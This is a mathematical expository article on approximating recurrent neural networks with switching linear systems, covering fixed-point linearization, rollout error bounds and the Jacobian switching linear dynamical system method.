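# Switching linear dynamical system surrogates for nonlinear recurrent networks

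## Recurrent networks, fixed points and linear approximations

A recurrent neural network processes sequences such as text, sound or recordings of brain activity. It keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and at each time step it computes a new state from the old one and the current input. Because the state carries over, an early input can affect a much later output. Engineers have applied these networks to speech and text, and neuroscientists use them to model how a population of neurons might carry out a task. In both uses, the trained network is hard to understand. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, observed that training specifies what a network should do but not how, so the mechanism remains unknown even to someone who can read every weight.

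One approach is to study a *surrogate*, a simpler dynamical system that should behave like the network and that mathematicians know how to analyse. Linear systems are the obvious candidates, but a single one can rarely reproduce a trained network's behaviour, so a switching linear surrogate combines several with a rule that determines which one applies at each step.

### The update rule

Write $h_t$ for the hidden state at step $t$, a vector with one entry per unit, and $u_t$ for the input. The network is then

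$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, u_t),$$

where training sets the parameters of $F$. A separate readout, usually linear, converts the state into an output. The possible states together make up the state space, and a run of the network traces a trajectory through it.

In the plainest design, the "vanilla" network, each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units' previous values and of the inputs, and passes it through a squashing function such as tanh:

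$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + B u_t + b).$$

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, adds gates to the vanilla network so that each unit can hold on to its value. Its update is $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry and $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new state. The gate $z_t$ has entries between 0 and 1 that depend on the previous state and the input. A unit keeps its old value when its entry of $z_t$ is near 0 and takes the proposed value when that entry is near 1. The network computes $\tilde h_t$ much as a vanilla network would, except that a second gate controls how much of the old state goes into it.

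### What a linear system can do

Suppose the update were linear, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B u_t$. (Adding a constant term would make it affine, but the literature mostly says "linear" for both.) The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $A$ would then give a complete solution. A right eigenvector $r$ is a direction that $A$ only rescales, so $A r = \lambda r$. A displacement of the state along $r$ is multiplied by $\lambda^k$ after $k$ steps. It fades if the eigenvalue $\lambda$ has magnitude below 1 and grows if the magnitude is above 1. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 leaves the displacement unchanged, which gives perfect memory. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and rotate the state in a plane, spiralling inwards or outwards according to their magnitude. A fading mode has a time constant of $1/|\ln|\lambda||$ steps, which is about 9.5 for an eigenvalue of 0.9 and about 100 for 0.99.

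Inputs need one more ingredient, the left eigenvectors $\ell_a$, which are the rows of the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the right eigenvectors. If $A$ has a full set of eigenvectors, then $k$ steps after an input $u$ arrives its remaining effect on the state is

$$A^k B u = \sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \, (\ell_a^\top B u).$$

The number in brackets measures how much of the input enters mode $a$. The power of the eigenvalue gives the share that remains, and the right eigenvector gives the direction of the resulting displacement of the state.

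Left and right eigenvectors coincide when $A$ is symmetric, but in trained networks they usually differ, with results that can surprise. Take two units with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In a linear network of two units, the first unit adds the second's value to its own at each step, while the second unit's value halves. The memory mode, with eigenvalue 1, has right eigenvector (1, 0) and left eigenvector (1, 2). A pulse of (0, 1) has no component along the right eigenvector, yet the state goes to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.25), and converges to (2, 0). A pulse of (2, −1) has a large component along the right eigenvector but decays to zero. The dot product of the left eigenvector with each pulse gives the first unit's final value, which is 2 for the first pulse and 0 for the second. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent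 dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, call the left eigenvector of the memory mode the selection vector.

Sussillo and Barak, like Mante and colleagues, write their networks in continuous time, with a formula for the velocity of the state. A mode then evolves as $e^{\lambda t}$, so perfect memory means an eigenvalue of 0, instead of 1 as in discrete time, and a fading mode has an eigenvalue with a negative real part.

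### Fixed points, slow points and the Jacobian

A *fixed point* for a given input $u^*$ is a state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged, so that $h^* = F(h^*, u^*)$. If the input changes, the fixed points may move or vanish. Close to a fixed point a first-order Taylor expansion turns the network into a linear system in the displacement from that point:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J_h\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J_u\,(u_t - u^*).$$

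The *recurrent Jacobian* $J_h$ holds the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state, and the *input Jacobian* $J_u$ holds those with respect to the input. For the vanilla network, the entry of $J_h$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $(1 - (h^*_i)^2)\,W_{ij}$, which is the weight times the slope of the tanh at unit $i$. When a unit is saturated, with a value close to +1 or −1, this slope is close to zero, so the unit hardly responds to its inputs and its row of $J_h$ nearly vanishes. Different units are saturated at different fixed points, so the same weights give different linear systems in different parts of state space.

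The eigenvalues of the recurrent Jacobian at a fixed point determine its type. If all have magnitude below 1, the point is *stable*, also called an attractor, and the state returns to it after any small push. A *saddle* has some eigenvalues with magnitude above 1 and some below, so the state approaches it along some directions and leaves along others. A *marginally stable* point has at least one eigenvalue with magnitude close to 1 and none clearly above it. When many marginally stable points lie along a curve and attract the state from either side, they form a line attractor, which can store a continuous quantity as a position along the curve.

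*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization near a fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. The theorem therefore does not cover perfect integrators, which are among the mechanisms people most want to study, although Smith and colleagues add that this gap has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

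Networks also use *slow points*, where the update moves the state only slightly. Linearizing around a slow point leaves a constant term, called the drift. Sussillo and Barak argue that linearization still makes sense if the linear term is larger than both the drift and the curvature that the approximation leaves out. At a true fixed point the drift is zero, so the approximation holds for small displacements. At a slow point the displacement must also be large enough for the linear term to exceed the drift, so the approximation holds only in a ring-shaped zone around the point. Their two-variable example shows why slow points matter. As one parameter changes, a stable point and a saddle merge and disappear, but trajectories still converge on the place where the two met and slow down as they pass through it.

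Sussillo and Barak find such points by numerical search. They define a function $q$, half the squared speed of the state, which is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives its discrete-time form as $q(h) = \tfrac12 \lVert F(h, u^*) - h \rVert^2$. Sussillo and Barak run the trained network on its task, collect states along the way, and start an optimizer from many of them. The optimizer lowers $q$ by changing the state, with the weights held fixed. They count a point as fixed if $q$ falls to about the numerical tolerance, and as slow if it only falls below some looser cutoff. They then compute the Jacobian at each point and its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Minimizing $q$ finds saddles as well as attractors and repellers, whereas running the network forward until it settles would find only attractors and running it backward would find only repellers.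 The search may miss points, because $q$ has many local minima and the outcome depends on the starting states.

The procedure is still standard. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applies fixed-point analysis to an image classifier called the Continuous Thought Machine. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues linearized a network that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The slowest mode had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words and the next two roughly 100, while the average review was about 175 words long. Only a few directions in state space could therefore carry information from the start of a review to its end.

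### Two test tasks

Much of the evidence on switching surrogates comes from two small artificial tasks.

The *3-bit flip-flop* is a memory task from Sussillo and Barak's paper. The network has three input channels and three outputs. Each channel is silent except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two channels. The network therefore stores three independent bits, which gives eight possible memories.

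Smith and colleagues use a 25-step version in which each channel is equally likely to carry −1, nothing or +1 at every step. Each channel therefore receives a pulse on about two steps out of three, and the network seldom has to hold a memory for long. They also encode each channel as a pair of numbers, [1, 0] for −1, [0, 1] for +1 and [0, 0] for no pulse, so that the network need not respond nonlinearly to its input. This encoding matters for linear surrogates because a linear map that sends +1 to zero must also send −1 to zero. With separate entries, the map can send one pulse to zero and pass on the other. This is necessary when an output is already at +1, since a +1 pulse should then have no effect but a −1 pulse should change the output.

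*Context-dependent integration* began as an experiment with monkeys. Mante and colleagues showed the animals a field of moving coloured dots, and a cue told them to report either the prevailing direction of motion or the prevailing colour. In the network version, two noisy streams of numbers represent motion and colour, and two further inputs, constant through the trial, indicate which stream is relevant. Mante and colleagues' network only had to output a choice of +1 or −1 at the end of the stimulus, whereas Smith and colleagues' network has to output the running sum of the relevant stream at each of 25 steps. In Smith and colleagues' version, each stream has a fixed mean within a trial, typically a few hundredths, and fluctuates around it with a standard deviation of 0.125.

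### Why one linear system is not enough

Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, explain that a linear system can only decay, grow, oscillate, or combine these behaviors in different directions, with exact memory and perfectly balanced oscillation as finely tuned special cases. Trained networks do several things that a linear system cannot.

A linear network cannot store separate stable memories. With a constant input, the fixed points of $h_t = A h_{t-1} + b$ are the solutions of $(I - A)h = b$. This equation has no solution, one solution, or a whole line or plane of solutions, because if two states are fixed, so is every state on the line through them. A line of fixed points can store a value, but if noise moves the state along the line, the state does not return to its original position.

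A linear system also cannot produce a limit cycle, which is an isolated loop that attracts nearby trajectories, as when a heartbeat recovers its rhythm after a disturbance. If a linear system can travel round a loop, it can also travel round the same loop at twice or half the size. The starting state therefore sets the amplitude, and any disturbance to the amplitude persists. Linear systems cannot produce chaos either. Chaotic trajectories stay within bounds while tiny differences between them grow. In a linear system, the difference between two trajectories follows the same rule $A$ everywhere, so a difference that grows exponentially keeps growing, and at least one of the trajectories goes to infinity.

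A single linear system also fails at the flip-flop task, because a pulse changes its output by the same amount whatever state it is in. A +1 pulse must lift an output from −1 to +1, a change of 2, and a second +1 pulse must then change nothing, but a linear system would add 2 again. A linear system fails at context-dependent integration too, though less badly. While the context stays fixed, the task is a running sum, which a linear system with an eigenvalue of 1 can compute. Across contexts, a single linear system would add the same mixture of both streams whatever the context.

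The remedy in each case is to let the linear system change:

$$h_t = A^{(k)} h_{t-1} + B^{(k)} u_t + b^{(k)}.$$

Each value of $k$ labels a *regime*, which is a linear system and the part of state space where it applies. A *switching rule* picks $k$ at every step. For context-dependent integration, two regimes and a rule based on the context signal would suffice. The flip-flop needs more regimes and a rule that depends on the state. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) prove a lower bound for piecewise-linear systems. If every fixed point is isolated and lies inside its region, and no region's map has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, then each region contains at most one fixed point, so eight separate stable memories require at least eight regimes.

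Vyas and colleagues divide the task of covering a network's state space with linear systems into three decisions: where to linearize, what the local system is, and when to switch between systems. The switching rule can depend on the current state or the input, or it can be a hidden random variable or a learned function. The number of regimes is also a choice, and Smith and colleagues note that having more of them makes a switching model more expressive but harder to interpret.

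## Fixed-point linearization as an unstated switching model

An analyst who finds a trained network's fixed points and computes the Jacobian at each has decided where to linearize and what the local systems are, but not when to switch between them. Any account of a whole trajectory that uses more than one linearization must switch at some point. For example, an analyst who describes the state leaving a saddle along its unstable direction and then settling at an attractor has switched from the saddle's linearization to the attractor's. The analyst is therefore using a switching surrogate, usually without stating its switching rule.

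Smith and colleagues point out that the standard search finds fixed points but does not link them to other states. To measure the method's accuracy, they needed a rule for making that link, and they chose the fixed point nearest to the current state in Euclidean distance, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues had done two years earlier. This rule, though the obvious choice, is a modelling assumption, and a network with a single unit is enough to show where it fails.

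### A network with one unit

Take the update

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1}).$$

It has three fixed points. The one at 0 repels nearby states because the slope there, which is the Jacobian for a single unit, is 2. The other two, at about ±0.957, attract nearby states because the slope there is 0.166. The network therefore stores one bit, the sign of its starting state.

Linearizing at the three points and applying the nearest-point rule gives a surrogate with three regimes. For positive states it is

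$$G(h) = \begin{cases} 2h & \text{if } h < 0.479,\\ 0.957 + 0.166\,(h - 0.957) & \text{if } h > 0.479,\end{cases}$$

and the negative side mirrors it. The boundary lies halfway between the fixed points. There the inner regime predicts 0.957, the outer regime predicts 0.878, and the network itself goes to 0.743. Both predictions are too high, and the surrogate jumps by 0.08 at a place where the network is perfectly smooth.

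There are two ways to test such a surrogate. In *one-step prediction* it starts every step from the network's true state. In a *rollout* it runs on from its own previous state without correction. From a start at 0.1, the results are:

| Step | Network | One-step prediction | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.751 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.904 | 0.931 |
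| 5 | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.953 |

The rollout is 26% too high at the third step but within 2% of the correct value at the fifth. The surrogate can therefore reliably predict which memory the network will settle into, but not how quickly it will settle.

### Which point governs a state

The nearest fixed point may not give the best linear approximation. For positive $h$, the curve $\tanh(2h)$ bends downwards, so both tangent lines lie above it and the lower one is always closer to the curve. The lines cross at 0.435, so the nearest-point rule uses the worse approximation between 0.435 and 0.479. Moving the boundary to 0.435 would remove the jump and cut the largest error for positive $h$ from 0.214 to 0.169, without changing the linear systems themselves. Distance is a poor guide here because the curve is almost straight near 0 and bends most sharply further out.

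Distance also depends on whether the network is written in terms of its units' summed inputs, before the nonlinearity, or their outputs. *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs)*, a 2023 paper, compares linearizing in these two variables. The two choices give different matrices at the same fixed point, although the linearized trajectories agree once both are expressed in the same variable. The nearest-point rule, however, can assign the same state to different regimes depending on the variable. In the one-unit network, the summed input at the outer fixed point is 1.915, so halfway is 0.957, which corresponds to an output of 0.743 instead of 0.479. A state with output 0.6 therefore belongs to the outer regime if distance is measured in outputs, but to the inner regime if it is measured in summed inputs.

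Between fixed points, both tangent approximations may be poor, and moving the switching boundary cannot fix that. Smith and colleagues state that a switching model built from fixed points would be very accurate if one knew how to select the right point and there were always one nearby. The one-unit network has no fixed point between 0 and 0.957, and every trajectory that starts near 0 has to cross the gap.

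### Which input to expand around

Fixed points depend on the input, so the analyst must choose an input before searching for them. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, a 2020 study of networks that sort documents into categories, uses zero input. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) uses the constant input that the network receives while it holds a stimulus in memory. For context-dependent integration, Smith and colleagues set the two noisy streams to zero and keep the context cue at its actual value. This gives each context its own set of fixed points, so the switching rule depends on the input as well as the state.

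The choice of $u^*$ is harmless when inputs stay close to it, but a large pulse can leave the surrogate at the wrong fixed point. Add an input to the one-unit network, so that $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + u_t)$, and expand around $u^* = 0$ as before. At −0.957 the unit is saturated, and the slope with respect to the input is only 0.083. Suppose the network is resting there when a pulse of 2 arrives. The true state moves to 0.085 and then climbs to +0.957, so the stored bit flips. The surrogate moves only to −0.791 and then returns to −0.957. A pulse of 1.92 is enough to bring the network's state to zero, whereas the surrogate would need one of 11.5.

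Expanding around the pulse instead does not help, because the fixed points that began at −0.957 and 0 merge and vanish when the input is held constant above about 0.53. No fixed point then remains near the state that the pulse acts on.

### How errors compound in a rollout

One-step prediction resets the surrogate to the truth at every step, so it cannot reveal how errors build up. To see how they do, write $F$ for the network's update, $G$ for the surrogate's, and $e_t$ for the distance between the surrogate's state $\hat h_t$ and the network's state $h_t$. Suppose that the surrogate errs by at most $d$ in any single step, and that the network's update stretches the difference between two states by a factor of at most $L$. Adding and subtracting $F(\hat h_{t-1})$ gives

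$$e_t \le \lVert G(\hat h_{t-1}) - F(\hat h_{t-1}) \rVert + \lVert F(\hat h_{t-1}) - F(h_{t-1}) \rVert \le d + L\,e_{t-1}.$$

The surrogate makes a new error at each step, and the network's own dynamics stretch or shrink the old one. If both start from the same state, then after $T$ steps

$$e_T \le d\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = d\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $dT$ when $L = 1$. With $d = 0.01$ and $T = 25$, the length of a trial in Smith and colleagues' tasks, the bound is about 0.98 for $L = 1.1$, 0.25 for $L = 1$ and 0.09 for $L = 0.9$. The same one-step accuracy can therefore mean a useless rollout in one network and a good one in another. If $L$ is below 1, the error never exceeds $d/(1 - L)$, however long the run.

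Both terms contribute to the error in the third step of the one-unit rollout. The surrogate starts that step from 0.400, while the true state is 0.375. Its new error at 0.400 is 0.136, and the network's update increases the old gap from 0.025 to 0.028, for a total error of 0.164. The one-step test measured an error of only 0.115 for this step because it started from the true state. The $d$ in the bound must cover the states that the surrogate visits, where its approximation may be worse than anywhere on the network's own path. A small one-step error can therefore make the surrogate look more accurate than it is, even when $L$ is known.

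The bound is also pessimistic, because $L$ is a worst case. In the one-unit network, $L$ is 2, the slope at zero, but the error shrinks once the state nears the attractor. The average stretching along a trajectory is a better summary. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) measures it with the largest Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the long-run growth rate per step of the product of successive Jacobians. The paper studies how closely small one-step discrepancies constrain a whole trajectory, and its result contains the same geometric sum, with $e^\lambda$ in place of $L$ and an extra constant for temporary growth. When $\lambda$ is positive, the time a small initial error takes to reach a given size grows only logarithmically as that initial error is reduced. At a growth factor of 1.1 per step, making the initial error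 ten times smaller adds about 24 steps.

### The sentiment network

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the nearest-point surrogate on their Yelp review classifier, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a gated design similar in purpose to the GRU. They searched at zero input and found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. Expanding around the average word vector instead made no difference because that vector is almost zero.

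For each word of a test review, they took the LSTM's true state, found the nearest fixed point, and used the two Jacobians there to predict the next state. The prediction error was around 10% of the length of the true state vector. When a neutral word barely moves the state, even predicting no change would give a small relative error. Words that push the state along the curve are a better test of the linearization.

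When they ran the linearized dynamics for many steps instead, the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged, so they reported one-step errors. The compounding bound may explain this divergence. The curve of fixed points is a line attractor, so $L$ is close to 1 in the direction that stores the network's prediction. Errors in the other directions mostly fade, but an error of 1% per word along this one could add up to 175% over a review of average length if every error had the same sign, and to about 13% if the signs were random.

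This divergence also made the linearized LSTM much less accurate than the original at classifying reviews, whereas a linear model trained directly on the task was only around 3% worse. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the problem is the approximation, not a lack of expressive power in linear models. Their finding of a line attractor does not depend on the rollout, however. When they started the LSTM itself from random visited states and gave it no input, it slowed almost to a stop within a few steps, as it should if it has a line attractor. Smith and colleagues later found the same divergence on their two test tasks and also used one-step prediction instead for this method.

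Another gap concerns how the network handles words such as "not" and "extremely". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020), shuffling the words of each review lowered accuracy by about 4%, so the network was doing more than adding up positive and negative words. To find out what else it was doing, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first trained networks on a toy language in which one token doubled the value of the next word and another reversed the sign of the next four. These modifiers pushed the state off the line attractor, into a region where the same word had a different effect, and kept it off the line for as long as they applied.

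Linearizing at fixed points on the line cannot show this, because a state pushed off the line may still have the same nearest fixed point. The nearest-point surrogate then applies the same input Jacobian to "good" whether or not "not" came before it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo instead linearized with respect to the input alone, at the state just after the modifier, whether or not that state was near a fixed point. In the toy network, this predicted the altered effect of the next word very well. They then applied the method to a GRU trained on Yelp reviews and measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian. "Not", "never" and "definitely" were among those that changed it most, and the state took 5 to 10 steps to return to the line after "not" or "extremely". Modifier effects occur away from the fixed points, but adding them to a simple word-counting model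 recovered more than 90% of the GRU's advantage over plain word counting.

### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees

The usual theoretical support for fixed-point analysis is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which is a purely local result. *A generalized Grobman-Hartman theorem* (2020) gives the classical form. Let $F$ be a smooth map with a smooth inverse, and let $p$ be a hyperbolic fixed point, meaning that no eigenvalue of the Jacobian $J$ at $p$ has magnitude 1. Then some neighbourhood of $p$ has a continuous change of coordinates $R$, with a continuous inverse, that turns the map into its linearization:

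$$R(F(h)) = J\,R(h).$$

The theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood, so it cannot show whether a state halfway between two fixed points lies in the neighbourhood of either.

The theorem does not guarantee that speeds are preserved either, because $R$ may stretch distances unevenly. The maps $h' = 0.9h$ and $h' = 0.5h$ are equivalent in the theorem's sense, since raising the size of $h$ to the power 6.58 turns one into the other, yet their time constants are 9.5 and 1.4 steps. An analyst who reads a time constant off an eigenvalue relies on the Taylor expansion, whose error becomes negligible for small enough displacements, not on Hartman–Grobman. A smooth change of coordinates would preserve the eigenvalues, but one does not always exist. *On a differentiable linearization theorem of Philip Hartman* (Newhouse, 2015) cites Hartman's example of a quadratic map in three dimensions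 that has none.

The theorem's most important limit for a switching surrogate concerns travel between fixed points. Newhouse calls the theorem inadequate for trajectories that move relatively far from a fixed point and later return, as a flip-flop network's do whenever a bit changes and later changes back. The theorem therefore supports each regime near its own fixed point, but not the rule for switching between regimes. It also does not apply to the sentiment network's line attractor, whose fixed points are marginally stable.

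### Linearizing along the trajectory

An analyst can avoid the gaps between fixed points by linearizing at the network's current state. The displacement there is zero, so the expansion reproduces the network's next state exactly. However, the analyst must run the nonlinear network to learn where to expand.

Methods for running recurrent networks in parallel get round this by guessing the whole trajectory and correcting it. Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, call their version DEER. It linearizes the network at every state of the current guess $h^{(i)}$ and solves the resulting linear system for the next guess:

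$$h_t^{(i+1)} = F(h_{t-1}^{(i)}, u_t) + A_t^{(i)}\,\bigl(h_{t-1}^{(i+1)} - h_{t-1}^{(i)}\bigr),$$

where $A_t^{(i)}$ is the recurrent Jacobian at $h_{t-1}^{(i)}$. This is Newton's method applied to all the time steps at once. A chain of linear updates is easy to split among processors, which is the reason for the exercise, and *ParaRNN* (2025) extends the approach to training nonlinear recurrent networks at the scale of large language models.

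For the one-unit network, started at 0.1 with a guess of zero for every later state, the first pass gives 0.197, 0.395, 0.790 and 1.579. The state doubles at each step after the first because the pass expands around zero. Later passes correct this by moving the expansion points. The second pass gives 0.197, 0.375, 0.636 and 0.870, and the third matches the true trajectory to three decimals.

Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues prove in *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* that DEER reaches the exact trajectory in at most as many passes as there are time steps. In practice, it can become numerically unstable before then if too many of the Jacobians' eigenvalues exceed 1 in magnitude. Their variant, ELK, limits how far each pass can move the guess. They also prove that DEER's convergence guarantee holds when the Jacobians are replaced with arbitrary finite matrices,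 because each pass still evaluates the nonlinear network and makes at least one more step exact. An accurate final trajectory is therefore not evidence that the matrices describe the network well.

Even with the true Jacobians, the resulting surrogate serves a human reader poorly. Over the example's four steps, the slopes are 1.92, 1.72, 1.19 and 0.54, whereas the fixed-point surrogate used only 2 and 0.166. Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, lists storing one full matrix per time step among the method's main resource demands. For a network of 100 units and a trial of 25 steps, that means 25 matrices of 10,000 entries each, and another trial produces another 25. The method provides no small set of regimes to inspect, and no rule for assigning a new state to one of them without first computing a new Jacobian.

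## How the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system works

Linearizing at fixed points after training provides no switching rule, and there may be no fixed point near the states that matter. Smith and colleagues address both problems during training with the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS). They train the recurrent network together with a function that learns where to linearize, so the network's weights can also change to improve the fit of the linear approximation.

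### One step of the surrogate

The JSLDS has a state of its own, $a_t$, with as many entries as the network's state $h_t$. At each step, an *expansion network* $E$ turns the previous surrogate state into an *expansion point*:

$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}).$$

(In the compounding bound $e_t$ was an error. From here on it is an expansion point.) The published version of $E$ is a perceptron, a feedforward network with no memory, whose two layers are each as wide as the recurrent network's state. The surrogate then takes a linear step around the expansion point:

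$$a_t - e_t = J_h(e_t, u^*)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J_u(e_t, u^*)\,(u_t - u^*).$$

Both Jacobians belong to the recurrent network $F$, so the surrogate shares the network's weights, $\theta$. The expansion network has separate weights, $\phi$, and supplies only a point, from which $\theta$ determines the matrices. Multiplying out gives the usual form of a switching surrogate:

$$a_t = J_h\,a_{t-1} + J_u\,u_t + \bigl[(I - J_h)\,e_t - J_u\,u^*\bigr].$$

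Each expansion point therefore defines a regime, with the bracketed expression as its constant term. After training, the surrogate can run on its own from a starting state and a sequence of inputs.

For example, in the one-unit network $\tanh(2h)$, suppose the surrogate state is 0.8 and $E$ returns the outer fixed point, 0.957. The surrogate then moves to 0.931, as it would under the nearest-point rule. But $E$ is learned, so the boundary between regimes need not lie halfway between the fixed points.

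The analyst still has to choose the input $u^*$. For context-dependent integration, Smith and colleagues again use the context cue alone. For the flip-flop they use zero, which is the input when there is no pulse, so every pulse is a full unit away from $u^*$. They describe zero as the average input, but it isn't, because each entry equals 1 on a third of the steps in their encoding.

The expansion network $E$ receives neither the current input nor the context cue. A pulse therefore cannot affect the choice of regime until the next step, and within a step the surrogate responds linearly to its input. $E$ can return different expansion points for the two contexts only where the surrogate's states already differ. In their appendix, Smith and colleagues suggest giving $E$ the current input, the previous expansion point or both, and leave the effects of these changes to future work.

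### Training the network and the surrogate together

During training, the network and the surrogate run on the same trials, and each state passes through the same readout. The total loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal L = \lambda_{\text{RNN}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{RNN}} + \lambda_{\text{JSLDS}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{JSLDS}} + \lambda_e R_e + \lambda_a R_a.$$

The two task losses, $\mathcal L_{\text{RNN}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{JSLDS}}$, measure how badly the network and the surrogate perform the task. The other two parts are a fixed-point penalty and a penalty on the gap between the states:

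$$R_e = \sum_t \lVert e_t - F(e_t, u^*) \rVert^2, \qquad R_a = \sum_t \lVert a_t - h_t \rVert^2.$$

The fixed-point penalty is twice Sussillo and Barak's function $q$, summed over the expansion points. Their search lowers $q$ by moving only the state, but co-training can lower it either by changing $E$ to return better points or by changing the network so that the points $E$ returns become fixed points.

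Each $a_t$ comes from the surrogate's own previous state, so the gap penalty measures the error of a rollout. Training therefore penalizes errors that build up over a trial, which a penalty on one-step prediction would not measure.

The optimizer updates $\theta$ and $\phi$ together at every iteration, using backpropagation through time. Because the surrogate's matrices depend on $\theta$, minimizing the surrogate's task loss also changes the recurrent network.

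Smith and colleagues publish weights for three experiments: the two test tasks and a model of neural recordings from a monkey making reaching movements.

| Part of the loss | Flip-flop | Context-dependent integration | Reaching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's task loss | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Surrogate's task loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed-point penalty | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gap between states | 10 | 10 | 20 |

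They advise giving the fixed-point penalty the highest priority, because expansion points that are far from fixed would defeat the purpose of the method. The gap penalty should be large enough to keep the two states close, but on some tasks it may compete with the task losses. They chose a weight of 3 for the flip-flop network because slightly favouring the network improved the results for both systems.

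They also suggest setting either task loss to zero. Setting $\lambda_{\text{JSLDS}} = 0$ is meant to make a nonlinear network more interpretable without trading off the two penalties against the surrogate's performance. The surrogate then learns the task only by following the network. Setting $\lambda_{\text{RNN}} = 0$ is meant for when the switching linear system is itself the goal, and the recurrent network is mainly a compact way to generate its matrices. The gap penalty is then the only part of the loss that depends on the network's own trajectory.

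### The term that the update omits

The constant term in a first-order Taylor expansion of the network around $e_t$ is $F(e_t, u^*)$. The JSLDS update uses $e_t$ instead, which omits the difference $F(e_t, u^*) - e_t$. This difference is zero at a fixed point, but $E$ rarely returns an exact fixed point. The fixed-point penalty therefore keeps the omitted difference small, as well as making the expansion points meaningful.

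In the one-unit network, suppose that $E$ returns 0.9 instead of the true fixed point, 0.957. The network maps 0.9 to 0.947, and the JSLDS update omits the difference of 0.047. From a state of 0.8, the network goes to 0.922. The full Taylor expansion around 0.9 gives 0.926, whereas the JSLDS update gives 0.879, so almost all of the surrogate's error comes from the omitted term. Expanding around the true fixed point would have given 0.931, which is more accurate than the JSLDS update. If $E$ kept returning 0.9, the surrogate would settle at 0.9 and store the wrong value.

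One advantage of omitting $F(e_t, u^*)$ is that the surrogate cannot copy the network's recurrent dynamics by having $E$ return the current state. If the update kept this term, such an $E$ would make the surrogate match the network exactly whenever $u_t = u^*$, but with new matrices at every step, which is the drawback of linearizing along the trajectory. In the published update, the same $E$ gives $a_t = a_{t-1}$ plus the effect of the input.

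A small residual $F(e) - e$ does not guarantee that the expansion point $e$ is close to a fixed point. If $e$ lies a short distance $d$ from a fixed point, along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the residual has size about $|1 - \lambda|\,d$. For a distance of 0.1, that is 0.083 when the eigenvalue is 0.166, but only 0.001 when it is 0.99. With a weight of 100, the penalty per step is 0.7 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. Co-training can therefore reduce the penalty by moving eigenvalues towards 1, without bringing the expansion points closer to fixed points.

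Slow points are a harder case. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) criticizes the standard search for its subjective speed thresholds and argues that linear approximations hold near fixed points but not near slow ones. Co-training removes the explicit threshold, although the weight on the fixed-point penalty still affects how much residual remains. At a slow point, however, the surrogate's update omits the network's drift. Without input, a surrogate state at such a point stays there while the network keeps moving. If the network moves 0.01 per step, the two would be 0.25 apart after a 25-step trial.

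This problem also arises in gain scheduling, where engineers control a nonlinear machine by combining linear controllers designed for several operating points. Leith and Leithead warn in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design* that designers cannot in general drop the constant terms of the local models. Doing so can make the combined system unstable.

### Whether the surrogate really switches

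A standard switching model has a finite list of regimes and jumps between them. The expansion network, in contrast, is continuous. A small change in the surrogate's state can produce a slightly different expansion point, and with it slightly different matrices. With the input held at $u^*$, the whole surrogate is a single nonlinear map,

$$G(a) = E(a) + J(E(a))\,(a - E(a)),$$

where $J$ is short for $J_h$. An analyst who reads stability and time constants off the eigenvalues of $J$ is assuming that $J$ describes how $G$ responds to small displacements. Smith and colleagues do not examine this assumption, but a short derivation from their equations can test it.

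Write $E'$ for the matrix of derivatives of $E$. Differentiating $G$ gives three kinds of term: one from the movement of the expansion point, one from the displacement around it, and one from the change in $J$. The last is multiplied by $a - E(a)$, so it vanishes at a state that coincides with its own expansion point. Such a state is also a fixed point of the surrogate. There,

$$G' = E' + J(I - E') = J + (I - J)E'.$$

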